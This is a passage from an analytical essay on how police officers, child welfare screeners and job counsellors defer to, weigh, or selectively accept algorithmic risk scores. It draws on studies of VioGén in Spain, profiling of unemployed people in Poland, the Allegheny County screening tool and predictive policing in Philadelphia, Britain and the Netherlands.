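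The ministry is now changing the assessment itself. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported on 3 December that the ministry was finalising new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. The government is a caretaker, so its successor will have to introduce the new protocol. In January officials told El País that they planned to add attempted strangulation, digital violence, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children, and to drop indicators that no longer predict violence. Better questions should produce fewer wrong ratings, but they would not give officers more time to check a rating or more reason to challenge one.

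### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Job centre staff in Poland departed from the software's result even less often. In 2014 the government began to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help a job centre could offer them. A counsellor asked the client a set of questions and entered the answers, and software calculated the profile. People in the third profile, who were classed as furthest from work, could get very little help. Counsellors could change the profile if they thought it was wrong.

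Polish job counsellors changed the computer's result in 0.58 percent of cases, or about one in 170, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz. The researchers gave reasons much like those in the Spanish case. Counsellors had little time to consider the result, feared trouble with their supervisors and tended to regard the computer as objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set out the data the system used in a regulation, when the constitution required a statute. The government abolished the system in 2019.

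### What rare overrides can show

Staff may leave a score unchanged because they agree with it. A Spanish officer who has spent hours on a case and filled in the form may find that the risk level matches their own view, because the developers chose indicators that an experienced officer would probably worry about anyway.

The Spanish rules make the 95 percent figure even harder to interpret, because officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. Suppose officers think the level is too low in 5 percent of cases and too high in another 10 percent. They can change only the first group, so the records would show 95 percent of levels unchanged even though officers disagreed with 15 percent. These officers would not be deferring to the score, since they change the level whenever they disagree with it and the rules allow a change.

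Officers can also shape the level through their answers, for example when they decide whether a shove counts as serious violence or whether a text message is a threat. The level would still be counted as unchanged. One woman told Eticas that police in one city refused her complaint and blamed her for what had happened. She travelled to another city, where officers treated her well and the system rated her as high risk. The police had a great deal of influence over her case, but none of it would appear in a count of overrides. In Poland, a counsellor could likewise get a different profile without an override by recording a different answer.

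Still, agreement is a less convincing explanation when overrides are as rare as they were in Poland, where counsellors could change a profile in either direction. If agreement alone explained the 0.58 percent override rate, counsellors would have had to sort people into three groups almost exactly as the formula did. Even two experienced counsellors would be unlikely to match each other that closely. Many counsellors probably formed no view of their own, in which case the software decided the profile even if nobody particularly trusted it.

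The best evidence that Spanish officers defer to the automatic result is that they relied on it more when the pandemic increased their workload, according to a 2020 study cited by Eticas. If officers kept the automatic risk level only because they agreed with it, being busier should have made no difference. But Eticas doesn't say how large the change was, and the cases that reached the police during lockdown may also have been different.

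A trial that withheld the score from some women would measure its influence directly, but researchers who have studied VioGén consider a control group impossible for legal and ethical reasons. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, suggested to The New York Times that people state their own decision before they see the machine's. If officers recorded a risk level before the software displayed one, the ministry could count how often the two differed and how often officers then adopted the software's level, without denying any woman an assessment.

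## The view that the score is one input among many

Call screeners in Allegheny County already did something close to what Agudo suggests when the county launched its tool in August 2016. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned from Hornby Zeller Associates, reports that screeners rated the children's risk and safety before running the tool, and that the software locked those ratings once the screeners had seen the score.

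Several researchers who have studied the county think its staff weigh the score against other evidence. If so, decisions should have moved towards the scores after the launch, whereas staff who ignored the scores would have gone on deciding as before. Staff should also go against a score when the caller's account or the family's records contradict it, which they would rarely do if they deferred to the score.

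### The fault that showed screeners wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a software fault from the tool's first 17 months to study what screeners did when the score was wrong. Whenever a screener ran the tool, the software looked up the family in the county's databases, and some of these queries wrongly returned zero. A mother with three earlier referrals might have been scored as having none. Other inputs differed only because the records changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator.

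The researchers compared the displayed score with a corrected score, which analysts calculated later from the right information. A longer reanalysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), gives counts for 10,946 referrals. The two scores matched in only 22 percent of them. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent and too high in 24 percent.

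Only about 10 percent of the scores were off by more than five points. But near the threshold for the "mandatory" label, even a small error could change whether a referral received the label, which required staff to get a supervisor's approval before closing the referral. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the label, 1,958 did not. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the fault as affecting a small fraction of referrals, which is true only of the larger errors.

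De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff simply followed the screen by grouping referrals by displayed score. A screener who went by the display would treat a family with a correct score of 13 the same as one shown a 13 that should have been an 18. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose corrected score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. They also investigated referrals that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

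Staff were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of the referrals that displayed the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake, so they discounted some wrong labels. At lower scores, they investigated referrals with inflated scores about as often as referrals for which the same score was correct, as one would expect if they were following the displayed score.

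When staff investigated a family despite a misleadingly low score, they were often right to do so. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators opened a service case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15 percent of the others.

Decisions also matched the scores more closely after the launch. Before it, staff investigated 58 percent of the referrals that the model would have put in the mandatory group, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent of that group. The overall rate stayed near 45 percent because they investigated fewer low-risk and moderate-risk referrals. The county changed its procedure at the same time, which may explain some of the shift. According to Hornby Zeller Associates, screeners began to make recommendations instead of only collecting information for supervisors, and the software began to copy families' service records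 into the case system. Screeners who could see a long history more easily might have investigated more of these families even without a score.

### What the fault proves about checking

The fault mostly distorted the scores of families with a history, because a query that wrongly returns a zero doesn't change the score of a family with nothing on record. Screeners may have investigated the families with a history because that history worried them, while giving the score little thought. Fogliato and colleagues confirmed that the errors were not random by showing that they could partly predict from a referral's characteristics how wrong its score would be.

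They therefore compared referrals that had the same corrected score, and also adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Staff were more likely to investigate a family whose displayed score was too low than a family with the same corrected score and an accurate display. If screeners had corrected every wrong score perfectly, the two rates would have been equal. The underestimated families were probably in more danger than their corrected scores implied, and investigators did offer them services more often. The result is hard to explain if staff simply followed the displayed score, but it doesn't measure how well screeners corrected wrong scores.

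The reanalysis also weakened the evidence about mistaken labels. Staff seemed to investigate the 41 referrals that carried the mandatory label in error more often than similar referrals without it, and those investigations seemed to lead to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias, though 41 cases are too few to confirm it. If so, screeners were better at protecting children from scores that were too low than at protecting families from mistaken labels.

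Screeners could have produced any of these patterns without noticing an error. The display gave no reasons for the score, so it would not have revealed a missing referral or jail term. A screener who read the file, formed a view and gave the number little weight would have ended up closer to the corrected score, because both drew on the same records. The fault shows that other evidence could outweigh the score, but not that screeners tested the score and found it wrong.

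The fault corrupted the inputs to the calculation, but screeners could still see the correct entries in the databases. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this unusual advantage a key reason for the result. Screeners cannot catch most wrong predictions by checking the databases. If a father with a clean record has recently become violent, his records are consistent with the low score, and only the call can reveal the danger. Green's doubts about human oversight also apply to errors of this kind, and the fault did not test whether screeners can catch them.

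Many of the screeners had also learned to read case records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examines how screeners' experience relates to their agreement with the score.

### What screeners look at besides the score

Decision records can't show what a screener was thinking. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, roughly five years after the tool's launch. They watched screeners make seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. Four screeners had never done the job without the tool.

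Staff said they decided whether to depart from a score mainly by considering the details of the allegation and the circumstances of the call. They asked who was calling, how that person knew the child and what the caller might want. Several of the calls the researchers observed were about families with high scores and many earlier referrals. The screeners thought some of these referrals came from parents reporting each other during a dispute, or from callers who had misunderstood another culture's way of raising children. They thought the earlier referrals had raised the score without showing that the child was in danger.

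Staff also asked whether a risk factor could affect the child. One high score seemed to depend on the records of a father who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff closed that referral because nothing else suggested immediate danger. Another family had a low score, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff sent the referral for investigation.

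This kind of reasoning could explain how screeners made up for wrong scores during the fault. Kawakami and colleagues present it as support for that explanation, but the support is indirect because they visited years later, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. They also had no data on what happened to the families, so although the screener may have been right about the jailed father, the interviews can't show how often such judgements are right.

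The score had the most influence when staff were unsure. All four supervisors and some screeners said it helped them with difficult calls. One screener found it useful when a caller complained of a dirty house, because it was hard to tell a real risk from a difference in values. Scores from about 10 to 14 helped least, and staff generally disregarded them. A screener who is undecided about a family learns little from a number in the middle of the scale, especially one given without reasons.

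### Guessing why a score is high

A screener needs some idea of what a score already includes to weigh it against the file. Suppose a screener is worried about a mother's drug use and sees a score of 16. If the model has already counted the drug use, the score gives less additional reason for concern than if it reflects something else. But the county told staff little about the model, because the model's designers feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

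Staff worked out for themselves how the tool scored cases. Screeners would "gamble on what this score's gonna be", as one put it, and then run the tool to see who was closest. They discussed surprising results across the office. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative included and compared the two scores.

The screeners were right about many of the main factors. They believed, broadly correctly, that scores rose with previous referrals, contact with public services, younger children and more people on the report. But they overgeneralised about the number of people, since more parents or alleged perpetrators raise the score while more children slightly lower it. One screener said the allegation made no difference, then saw the score rise after adding new allegations to an existing case. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 when nothing seemed to have changed.

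A screener who guesses wrong about what produced a score can end up discounting a sound one. For example, a screener may set aside a 17 because they think it reflects a large family, when it actually reflects a parent's time in jail. Screeners may also count the same evidence twice, once in the file and again in the score. Several told Kawakami and colleagues that they would make better use of the tool if it showed which factors contributed to the score.

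### When staff feel pressed to agree

Some staff followed the score even when they didn't believe it. They knew an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the mandatory label, and several thought there was an unstated limit. They also had to write an explanation for each override, which they found tedious. Some had used these explanations to point out flaws in the tool and got replies with reasons the score was right. They came to think there was no point in objecting, and believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

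Investigators put pressure on supervisors in the other direction by complaining about needless cases. A supervisor couldn't easily justify a case to them by citing the score, because investigators never see it. The researchers watched a supervisor close a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators. One screener thought the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. Because of these pressures, it is risky to assume that staff who followed the score trusted it, or that those who overrode it thought it was wrong.

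Staff could also misjudge how much they relied on the score. One screener said it had never changed their recommendation, but Kawakami and colleagues then saw the same person switch from closing a referral to investigating it after a high score appeared. The score was below the mandatory level, yet the screener explained, "I have to recommend it". This was close to deference, even though most people in the office described the score as a minor influence.

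### A different question from the one the model answers

Screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now, not whether a court will remove the child within two years. A teenager who skips school may have a high score because of years of family history, and a supervisor who sees no danger in the truancy may close the referral. The supervisor can accept that the family's long-term risk is high and still think this call doesn't justify an investigation.

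Kawakami and colleagues found that some staff objected to deciding on long-term risk because they saw their job as responding to immediate danger. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how much weight to give it when the call itself was reassuring. One screener distrusted removal as a measure of risk because only the agency can remove a child, so investigating a family itself raises the chance of removal.

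The developers chose the longer horizon to offset screeners' focus on the present. In 2018 a county official described the resistance as a problem of screeners not trusting the score, but the interviews suggest that trust was only part of the problem. A screener could believe that the prediction was accurate and still think that long-term risk was the wrong thing to predict. When a screener disagrees with the score for this reason, a later removal doesn't prove that the screener misjudged the call.

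### What screeners told the county's evaluators

Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed the screeners twice, in September 2016 and in early 2017, when 18 of the 21 replied. Seven said they always or almost always used the score to inform their recommendation, six said they did so occasionally, and five said never or almost never. Three of those who didn't use it said they had made up their minds before running the tool.

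Half of the 18 screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. All 18 had seen scores that seemed wrong, and 13 said this happened occasionally. Nine said they told a supervisor about such scores, and three said they went back to the records. These answers support the view that screeners check the score, though the evidence is self-reported.

The second survey took place while the fault was producing wrong scores. The screeners were right that scores were often wrong, but they don't seem to have found out why. Their stated complaints were about other things, such as the tool's failure to recognise that a family was improving.

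Eleven of the 18 screeners rarely or never searched the records again after a high score. Most of those who gave a reason said they had already searched, as a careful screener would. But one said that the score stood for the information the tool had pulled, and a screener who thinks this way is using the score in place of the records. Before the launch, some screeners had consulted the data warehouse for fewer than half of their calls, so they might not have searched the records even without a score.

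Eubanks reports that screeners had asked to change their ratings. In the surveys, Hornby Zeller Associates record a similar suggestion from one respondent, who wanted the ratings unlocked so that staff could adjust their recommendations. This confirms that the wish existed but does not show that it was common.

### Racial disparities with and without the score

If staff weigh the score against other evidence, the racial disparities in their decisions should differ from those the score alone would produce. Just over 13 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of all child welfare referrals there involve a Black child. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county investigates every child with a high score and no one else.

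The county then sent better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The rule would have sent 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 percent and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points. The main finding held, but the score alone, which had looked more accurate overall than staff, now looked slightly less accurate. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

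Under the imaginary rule, more families would also have been investigated in total, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that using the score alone would lead to the same number of investigations as staff decisions did. On that assumption, 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of the others would have been selected, a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 9 for staff. The choice of cut-off therefore explains only part of the difference.

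GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes one way staff may have narrowed the gap. A screener dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to a family's current situation. If Black parents more often have such records, ignoring the old ones would bring the rates closer together. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff responded to the score differently depending on a child's race. The gap narrowed because staff also relied on other information.

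A narrower gap does not prove that staff used this information well. If they had followed the imaginary rule for half the children and tossed a coin for the rest, they would have investigated 59 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children. That would have halved the rule's gap without any judgement. The comparison is good evidence that staff didn't defer to the score, but much weaker evidence that they improved on it.

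### Comparing decisions before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never intended staff to base decisions on the score alone, and they compare staff decisions made with the tool to those made before it launched. Their data cover 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. Among referrals with similar characteristics and the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and shrank by 3.1 points.

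The table shows the gap in investigation rates between Black children and the comparison group, in percentage points. Stapleton and colleagues count children, while the others count referrals.

| Analysis | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

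Staff and the score can each reduce the disparity that the other would produce alone. Cheng and colleagues compare decisions made with the tool to the score alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them to decisions staff made before they had the tool.

A score with a wide racial gap can still narrow the gap in staff decisions, because staff used to treat Black and white families differently even when they would have had the same score. For example, more Black families than white families score 19, but before the launch, staff were also more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family that would have scored 19. With the tool, both families get the same label and the same recommendation, so staff have less room to treat them differently.

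The figures fit this account. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the racial gap fell by 6 points from about 9. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the rule that makes investigation the default for the highest scores. They also found that racial gaps varied less from screener to screener after the launch. The share of referrals that staff closed but that led to foster care within six months fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children, which suggests that the tool mainly led staff to investigate high-risk white families they would otherwise have missed.

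Referrals involving Black children had been 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this gap narrowed too, by 1.9 points. Since investigators don't see the score, the change presumably came from the mix of families they visited. Rittenhouse and colleagues then added a control group, made up of abuse reports that the county must always investigate. They estimated a similar fall of 1.7 points, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual.

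The different baselines do not explain everything in the table. All three analyses compare staff before and after the launch, but only Rittenhouse and colleagues find a clear improvement. Their pre-launch period begins in 2010 and the others' in 2015, which may account for some of the difference. Fogliato and colleagues' estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 3 points, and their result for the highest-risk referrals is in the same direction as Rittenhouse and colleagues'.

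In the year-by-year figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool arrived and then partly widened again, but the drop among the highest-risk referrals lasted. The evidence for a lasting effect is therefore strongest for families with the highest scores. Two of the three researchers built the tool, so they have a stake in the answer, and they also disclose interests in a data consultancy. The researchers who found little change did not build the tool.

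### Whether other agencies would see the same

Evidence from Colorado supports parts of the Allegheny account. In their randomised trial, Grimon and Mills found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations, but the reduction was among children with low scores, whereas in Allegheny County it was largest among those with high scores. Black children made up only 4 percent of the children involved with the Colorado agency, so the two places are hard to compare. Wildeman and colleagues found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones, much as Allegheny's staff did.

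Allegheny County's screeners also have advantages that many practitioners lack. They can open the records behind the score, they speak to the caller, and a supervisor reviews each recommendation. Officers at the Seville police station that received about 20 new cases a day have much less opportunity to weigh a score against other information. Even in Allegheny County, one screener told Kawakami and colleagues that they usually followed the tool's recommendation more when in a hurry.

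## The view that the score is followed only when it agrees

Some researchers think that practitioners with firm opinions are prone to selective adherence, accepting a score mainly when it confirms what they already believe. Most of the evidence for this comes from policing. A police officer may have patrolled the same streets for ten years and usually has an opinion about where crime happens before seeing a forecast, while a call screener often knows nothing about a family before the call.

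When the score differs from their own judgment, practitioners who weigh it sometimes change their decision, whereas those who adhere to it selectively do not. In its pure form, then, selective adherence means that the score never changes a decision staff have already reached. It could still make them more confident, or determine the outcome when they had no view of their own.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who used the term in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), worried that officials might accept a bad score for a member of a minority but question the same score for someone else. A tool could then give official backing to their stereotypes. In one of their Dutch experiments, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear when the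 researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

### An experiment with Dutch police officers

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied professional intuition instead of stereotypes. In May 2021, four local police departments in the Netherlands sent an online survey to about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one scenario. In each scenario, officers were asked to help close off the area after a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of two places to go, and the officer then chose between them.

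The researchers had already asked other officers where they expected suspects to flee. Those officers said that cash machine robbers almost always leave by the highway in fast cars. In the cash machine scenario, the system recommended either a place near the highway, which matched this intuition, or a place that contradicted it. Some officers also saw a short explanation, for example that robbers often flee by the highway. The researchers randomly assigned which version each officer saw in each scenario. The 124 officers completed 294 scenarios in total and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete).

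| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice fitted intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment, by a statistically significant average of about 0.4 points. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias. At one point they write that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought, but their averages don't support "only". Officers rated their trust above the midpoint of the scale even for unexplained advice that contradicted them.

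The evidence about what officers did is weaker than the evidence about trust. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of following the advice, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 60 percent. At 28 percent, a trust gap of 0.4 points would raise the odds by only about 10 percent, so officers who followed contradicting advice half the time would follow fitting advice about 52 percent of the time. Fit may also have affected their choices in ways that the trust ratings missed, but the main analysis does not directly compare how often officers followed each kind of advice.

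Explanations made no significant difference to trust. The estimated gain was 0.13 points, but the margin of error reached 0.4, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the effect of fit with intuition. On average, explanations seemed to help a little when the advice contradicted intuition and not at all when it fitted. An agency would want that pattern, but it could easily have arisen by chance. The explanations were also very short, and an officer may need more than a sentence or two to give up a belief reinforced by years of work.

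### What a mock system cannot show

The scenarios had no correct answer. An officer who distrusted the advice to ignore the highway may have been right, so the experiment can show that officers preferred advice they agreed with, but not that this preference was a mistake.

The system also had no track record. After a year of use, officers might follow it against their instincts if they had seen it find suspects, or ignore it even when it agreed with them if they had seen it fail. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs where people have long used highly reliable systems. Their experiment could not reproduce that history, and it did not reproduce the pressure of a live pursuit, in which an officer has seconds to decide and often works in a team.

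It is also hard to tell how much the advice influenced officers. The researchers included a group that received no recommendation, then left it out of the analysis because it did not suit their hypotheses. That group could have shown how often officers chose each place without advice. The researchers also counted advice as "fitting" if it matched what officers in general had told them. Participants rated this advice as closer to their own judgement, but some may have preferred the other place from the start.

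### Patrol officers in Philadelphia

Field studies describe officers treating forecasts in several ways that are easy to confuse. Some officers ignore a forecast and patrol as they would have without it. Others decide what to do first, then cite a score to support the decision. In some forces a specialist edits the forecast before patrols see it, so officers may follow a forecast that differs from the software's output.

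Philadelphia's police tested crime forecasts in a citywide trial in 2015 and 2016. For each eight-hour shift, software called HunchLab predicted crime in three 500-foot squares in every participating district. Some districts assigned a patrol car to the squares. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, draws on just over 100 shifts that researchers spent riding in these cars.

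Officers often judged the squares by what they already knew. Two officers said two squares near main roads and shops made more sense than a third in a quiet corner of the district. But they complained about those two as well, because the software had chosen roughly the same squares three nights running and nothing violent had happened there. They also said the software had not moved a square after a recent homicide a block outside it. Ratcliffe and colleagues think the officers expected more shootings nearby, since retaliation often follows within a few blocks.

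Other officers and supervisors rejected the idea that a computer could predict crime. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Yet the department accepted its ordinary crime maps, which used the same data, and a supervisor invited the researchers to look at them if they wanted to see where crime really happened. This contrast is the trial's best evidence for selective adherence, because officers welcomed data that illustrated what they knew and resented data that contradicted it. But the forecasts also came with an assignment, while the crime maps left officers free to patrol as they liked, and officers may have objected mainly to being assigned where to patrol.

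Much of the anger was about workload rather than accuracy. Officers assigned to the squares were supposed to stay out of most calls elsewhere, and they felt they were leaving their share of the work to colleagues. They could back up an officer who asked for help, but many did not understand this early in the trial. One officer with ten calls waiting scoffed at the idea of patrolling a square. The department provided no extra staff for the trial, so even officers who believed the forecast had a reason to resent it.

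A minority of officers found the squares useful. One officer with years in her district discovered streets she had never patrolled. Others used the quiet time to talk to residents and pick up information about recent crimes. In these cases the forecast took officers somewhere they would not otherwise have gone.

Officers also went to squares they thought were wrong. The two who saw no sense in the quiet square patrolled it anyway, one December night after nine, and told some children playing in the street to go indoors. A complaint about a forecast therefore doesn't show that the officer ignored it. Officers probably had more freedom to ignore forecasts in the districts where commanders only mentioned the squares at roll call and asked patrols to visit when they could, but the researchers did not ride along there. Nor can we tell how often those officers made the visits from the effects on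 crime, which were beneficial only for marked cars in the property crime squares.

### British officers who called the forecasts obvious

In Britain, some police complained that they already knew what the forecasts predicted. For *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four police organisations, including frontline officers, data analysts and developers of the tools. A detective inspector had tried a tool for domestic violence, and it directed her to the people and places she already expected to be involved. The head of a digital policing unit mocked forecasts of shoplifting in shopping malls.

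Other interviewees thought the forecasts were biased, because police data record where officers chose to look as well as where crime occurred. One noted that the police disproportionately stop and search young black men, so a model built on those records would direct officers back to them. Another said that extra patrols at a hotspot generate extra records, which make the place look worse the next time the software runs.

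An officer could dismiss almost any forecast by calling it obvious when it matched the officer's own opinion and probably the product of bad data when it didn't. Either complaint can be fair about a particular forecast, and the concern about bias is well founded. But an officer who always makes one or the other can't learn anything from the software. Sandhu and Fussey don't show how many officers held both views.

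The most sceptical officers said they would switch the tools off and rely on their own judgement. A chief inspector who was helping to develop one of the tools expected such resistance. He proposed to award officers points for visiting a hotspot and completing a task there, and to publish their scores. Some officers who knew of the plan said they would turn the software on but rarely follow it. A usage log would then make the tool look popular, even though the patrols had not changed.

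The interviews show that some officers were prepared to ignore forecasts while appearing to use them, but the researchers did not report whether they did so. Senior contacts in each force helped to recruit the interviewees, so the study can't show how common such intentions were.

### Scores that support a decision already made

An officer can also take a score seriously and still use it mainly to support an existing view. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven members of an English police force that scores every suspect and convicted offender in its database. The software multiplies a person's estimated risk of reoffending by a measure of harm, in which a murder counts for 100 and a burglary for 40. Officers see a ranked list and filter it by area, age, type of offence or date of release from custody, so their own priorities determine which names they look at.

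Officers often already know the people with the highest scores, and in those cases the score only confirms their opinion. The score also makes decisions easier to defend. A chief inspector explained that if the team looks into a high score and decides to do nothing, it can at least show that it looked. The same officer feared what would happen if someone came to harm and the score was on the system but nobody had read it. At meetings about resources, officers who want to set a score aside have to say why.

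When professionals follow a score only if it agrees with their own judgment, it may change how they justify a decision more than the decision itself. That can still matter to the person being scored. For example, a sergeant who already wants to focus on a particular man might cite his high score. Colleagues may then find the choice harder to question than if the sergeant had cited only experience, even though the score played no part in it.

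One case in the interviews doesn't fit selective adherence, because the score contradicted the officers' first assessment and changed what the police did. Officers attended an incident in which one brother had threatened another, but they didn't recognise how dangerous it was. The incident later received a very high score, and a colleague looked into why. The records suggested that the young man who had made the threat might well attack his brother with a knife, so the force introduced much stricter safeguards.

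Officers rejected another high score after the same kind of check. A woman was on a most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 other people, in a murder inquiry. They had not charged her, and officers who read the files took her off the list. In both cases officers based their decision on the files, which is closer to weighing the score than to accepting it only when they agree with it. However, Marciniak chose interviewees from a list of the tool's keenest users, and their colleagues may have checked less carefully.

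### Tools completed after the decision

Child protection workers sometimes complete a risk form after making the decision it is supposed to inform. Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys found this in Queensland, Australia, where the state required staff to use Structured Decision Making forms. In *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2010), they report that practitioners generally did not use the forms to help them decide. Staff tended to treat them as paperwork that showed managers they had followed the procedure, and some adjusted their answers to get the result they thought was right.

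Suppose a social worker visits a family and decides that the children need a formal protection plan. Back at the office, the worker fills in the risk form, and the total is one point short of "high risk". The worker reconsiders a borderline question about the mother's drinking and changes the answer from "no" to "yes", which raises the total to "high risk". An analyst who later read the file would see a high score and a matching decision and count the case as agreement, although the decision determined the score.

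Forming a view before seeing the score matters less when that view is provisional. The Colorado teams that Wildeman studied also did this, but the score could still surprise them because the software calculated it from records they did not control. A practitioner who has already made a final decision and also fills in the form can fill it in so that the score matches the decision.

Staff may also adjust answers to obtain something for a family. Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency in the American Midwest. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2024) describes a questionnaire about a child's needs and strengths that the agency also used to set payments to foster parents. Caseworkers sometimes raised a child's ratings so that the foster parents would receive more money and keep the child. They wanted to prevent the child from having to move again, not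 to confirm a belief about risk.

Marciniak cites studies by Robinson and by Hannah-Moffat and colleagues in which probation officers also used their discretion in answering the assessment questions to get scores that matched their own judgement. Some did it to counter what they saw as racial bias in the tool. That may have been fairer to the person being assessed, but it also hid their disagreement with it from anyone who might have corrected the tool.

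Altered answers can also mislead an agency that later uses its files to test the form. The form may seem to predict harm well because experienced workers adjusted the totals to reflect what they knew. The agency could then wrongly conclude that the questions work and that less experienced staff can rely on them. Automated models such as Allegheny County's largely avoid this problem.

### When a specialist rewrites the forecast

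The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, divided each area into squares 125 metres wide and estimated the chance of particular crimes in each one. According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, specialists at an information hub combined these estimates with other police information and recommended where to send patrols. The police began to phase the system out in December 2025 after an evaluation.

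*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, reports a 31-month study of these specialists, known as intelligence officers. At first the intelligence officers passed the forecasts on to police managers. Later they interpreted the forecasts, then began to choose among them, and eventually substituted their own judgements. Managers wanted to know why an area needed attention, and the intelligence officers, who could not see how the model had reached a forecast, supplied their own reasons.

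Some of this editing was necessary because the map could show hotspots across an entire district, or predict thefts from cars in places where cars were not allowed. Other choices had little to do with crime. Two intelligence officers once had to choose between two hotspots that came up regularly and two new ones. They picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the old ones and stop taking the forecasts seriously.

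Intelligence officers also added possible suspects from other databases and put them on the same slide as the forecast. At one briefing, patrol officers objected that the forecast was for public nuisance but the man on the slide was a much more serious criminal. The commander answered that the intelligence department must have had a reason, and the discussion ended. Other patrol officers said the model was too complex for them to question. One thought a neighbourhood officer's opinion was subjective by comparison and might reflect a personal agenda.

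These patrol officers belonged to the same national force as the participants in Selten and colleagues' experiment, yet they accepted forecasts that did not always make sense to them. The editing may partly explain the difference, because intelligence officers chose and presented forecasts so that patrols would accept them, whereas officers in the experiment received advice that contradicted their own judgment. The patrols in the briefing room also had a commander who expected them to follow the slide. They believed they were deferring to the model, though some of what they followed was a colleague's opinion.

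Selective adherence can therefore happen before a forecast reaches the officer who acts on it. If a specialist drops every hotspot that seems implausible, patrols can never reject those hotspots themselves. Someone who counted visits to the places on the slide might conclude that the software had great influence, even though the specialist had chosen many of those places for other reasons. Marciniak cites similar behaviour in research by Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese, in which analysts adjusted settings, corrected inputs and overruled results.

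### When discounting a forecast is good judgement

A practitioner who trusts a score more when it agrees with their own judgment isn't necessarily biased. Suppose an officer choosing between two places would be right in 80 of 100 pursuits, a system would be right in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 62 pursuits and be right in 56 of those, or 90 percent. In the 38 where they disagree, the system will be right in only 14, or 37 percent. The officer has good reason to trust the advice when it agrees and to reject it when it doesn't, unless something about the situation shows that it is one of the 14.

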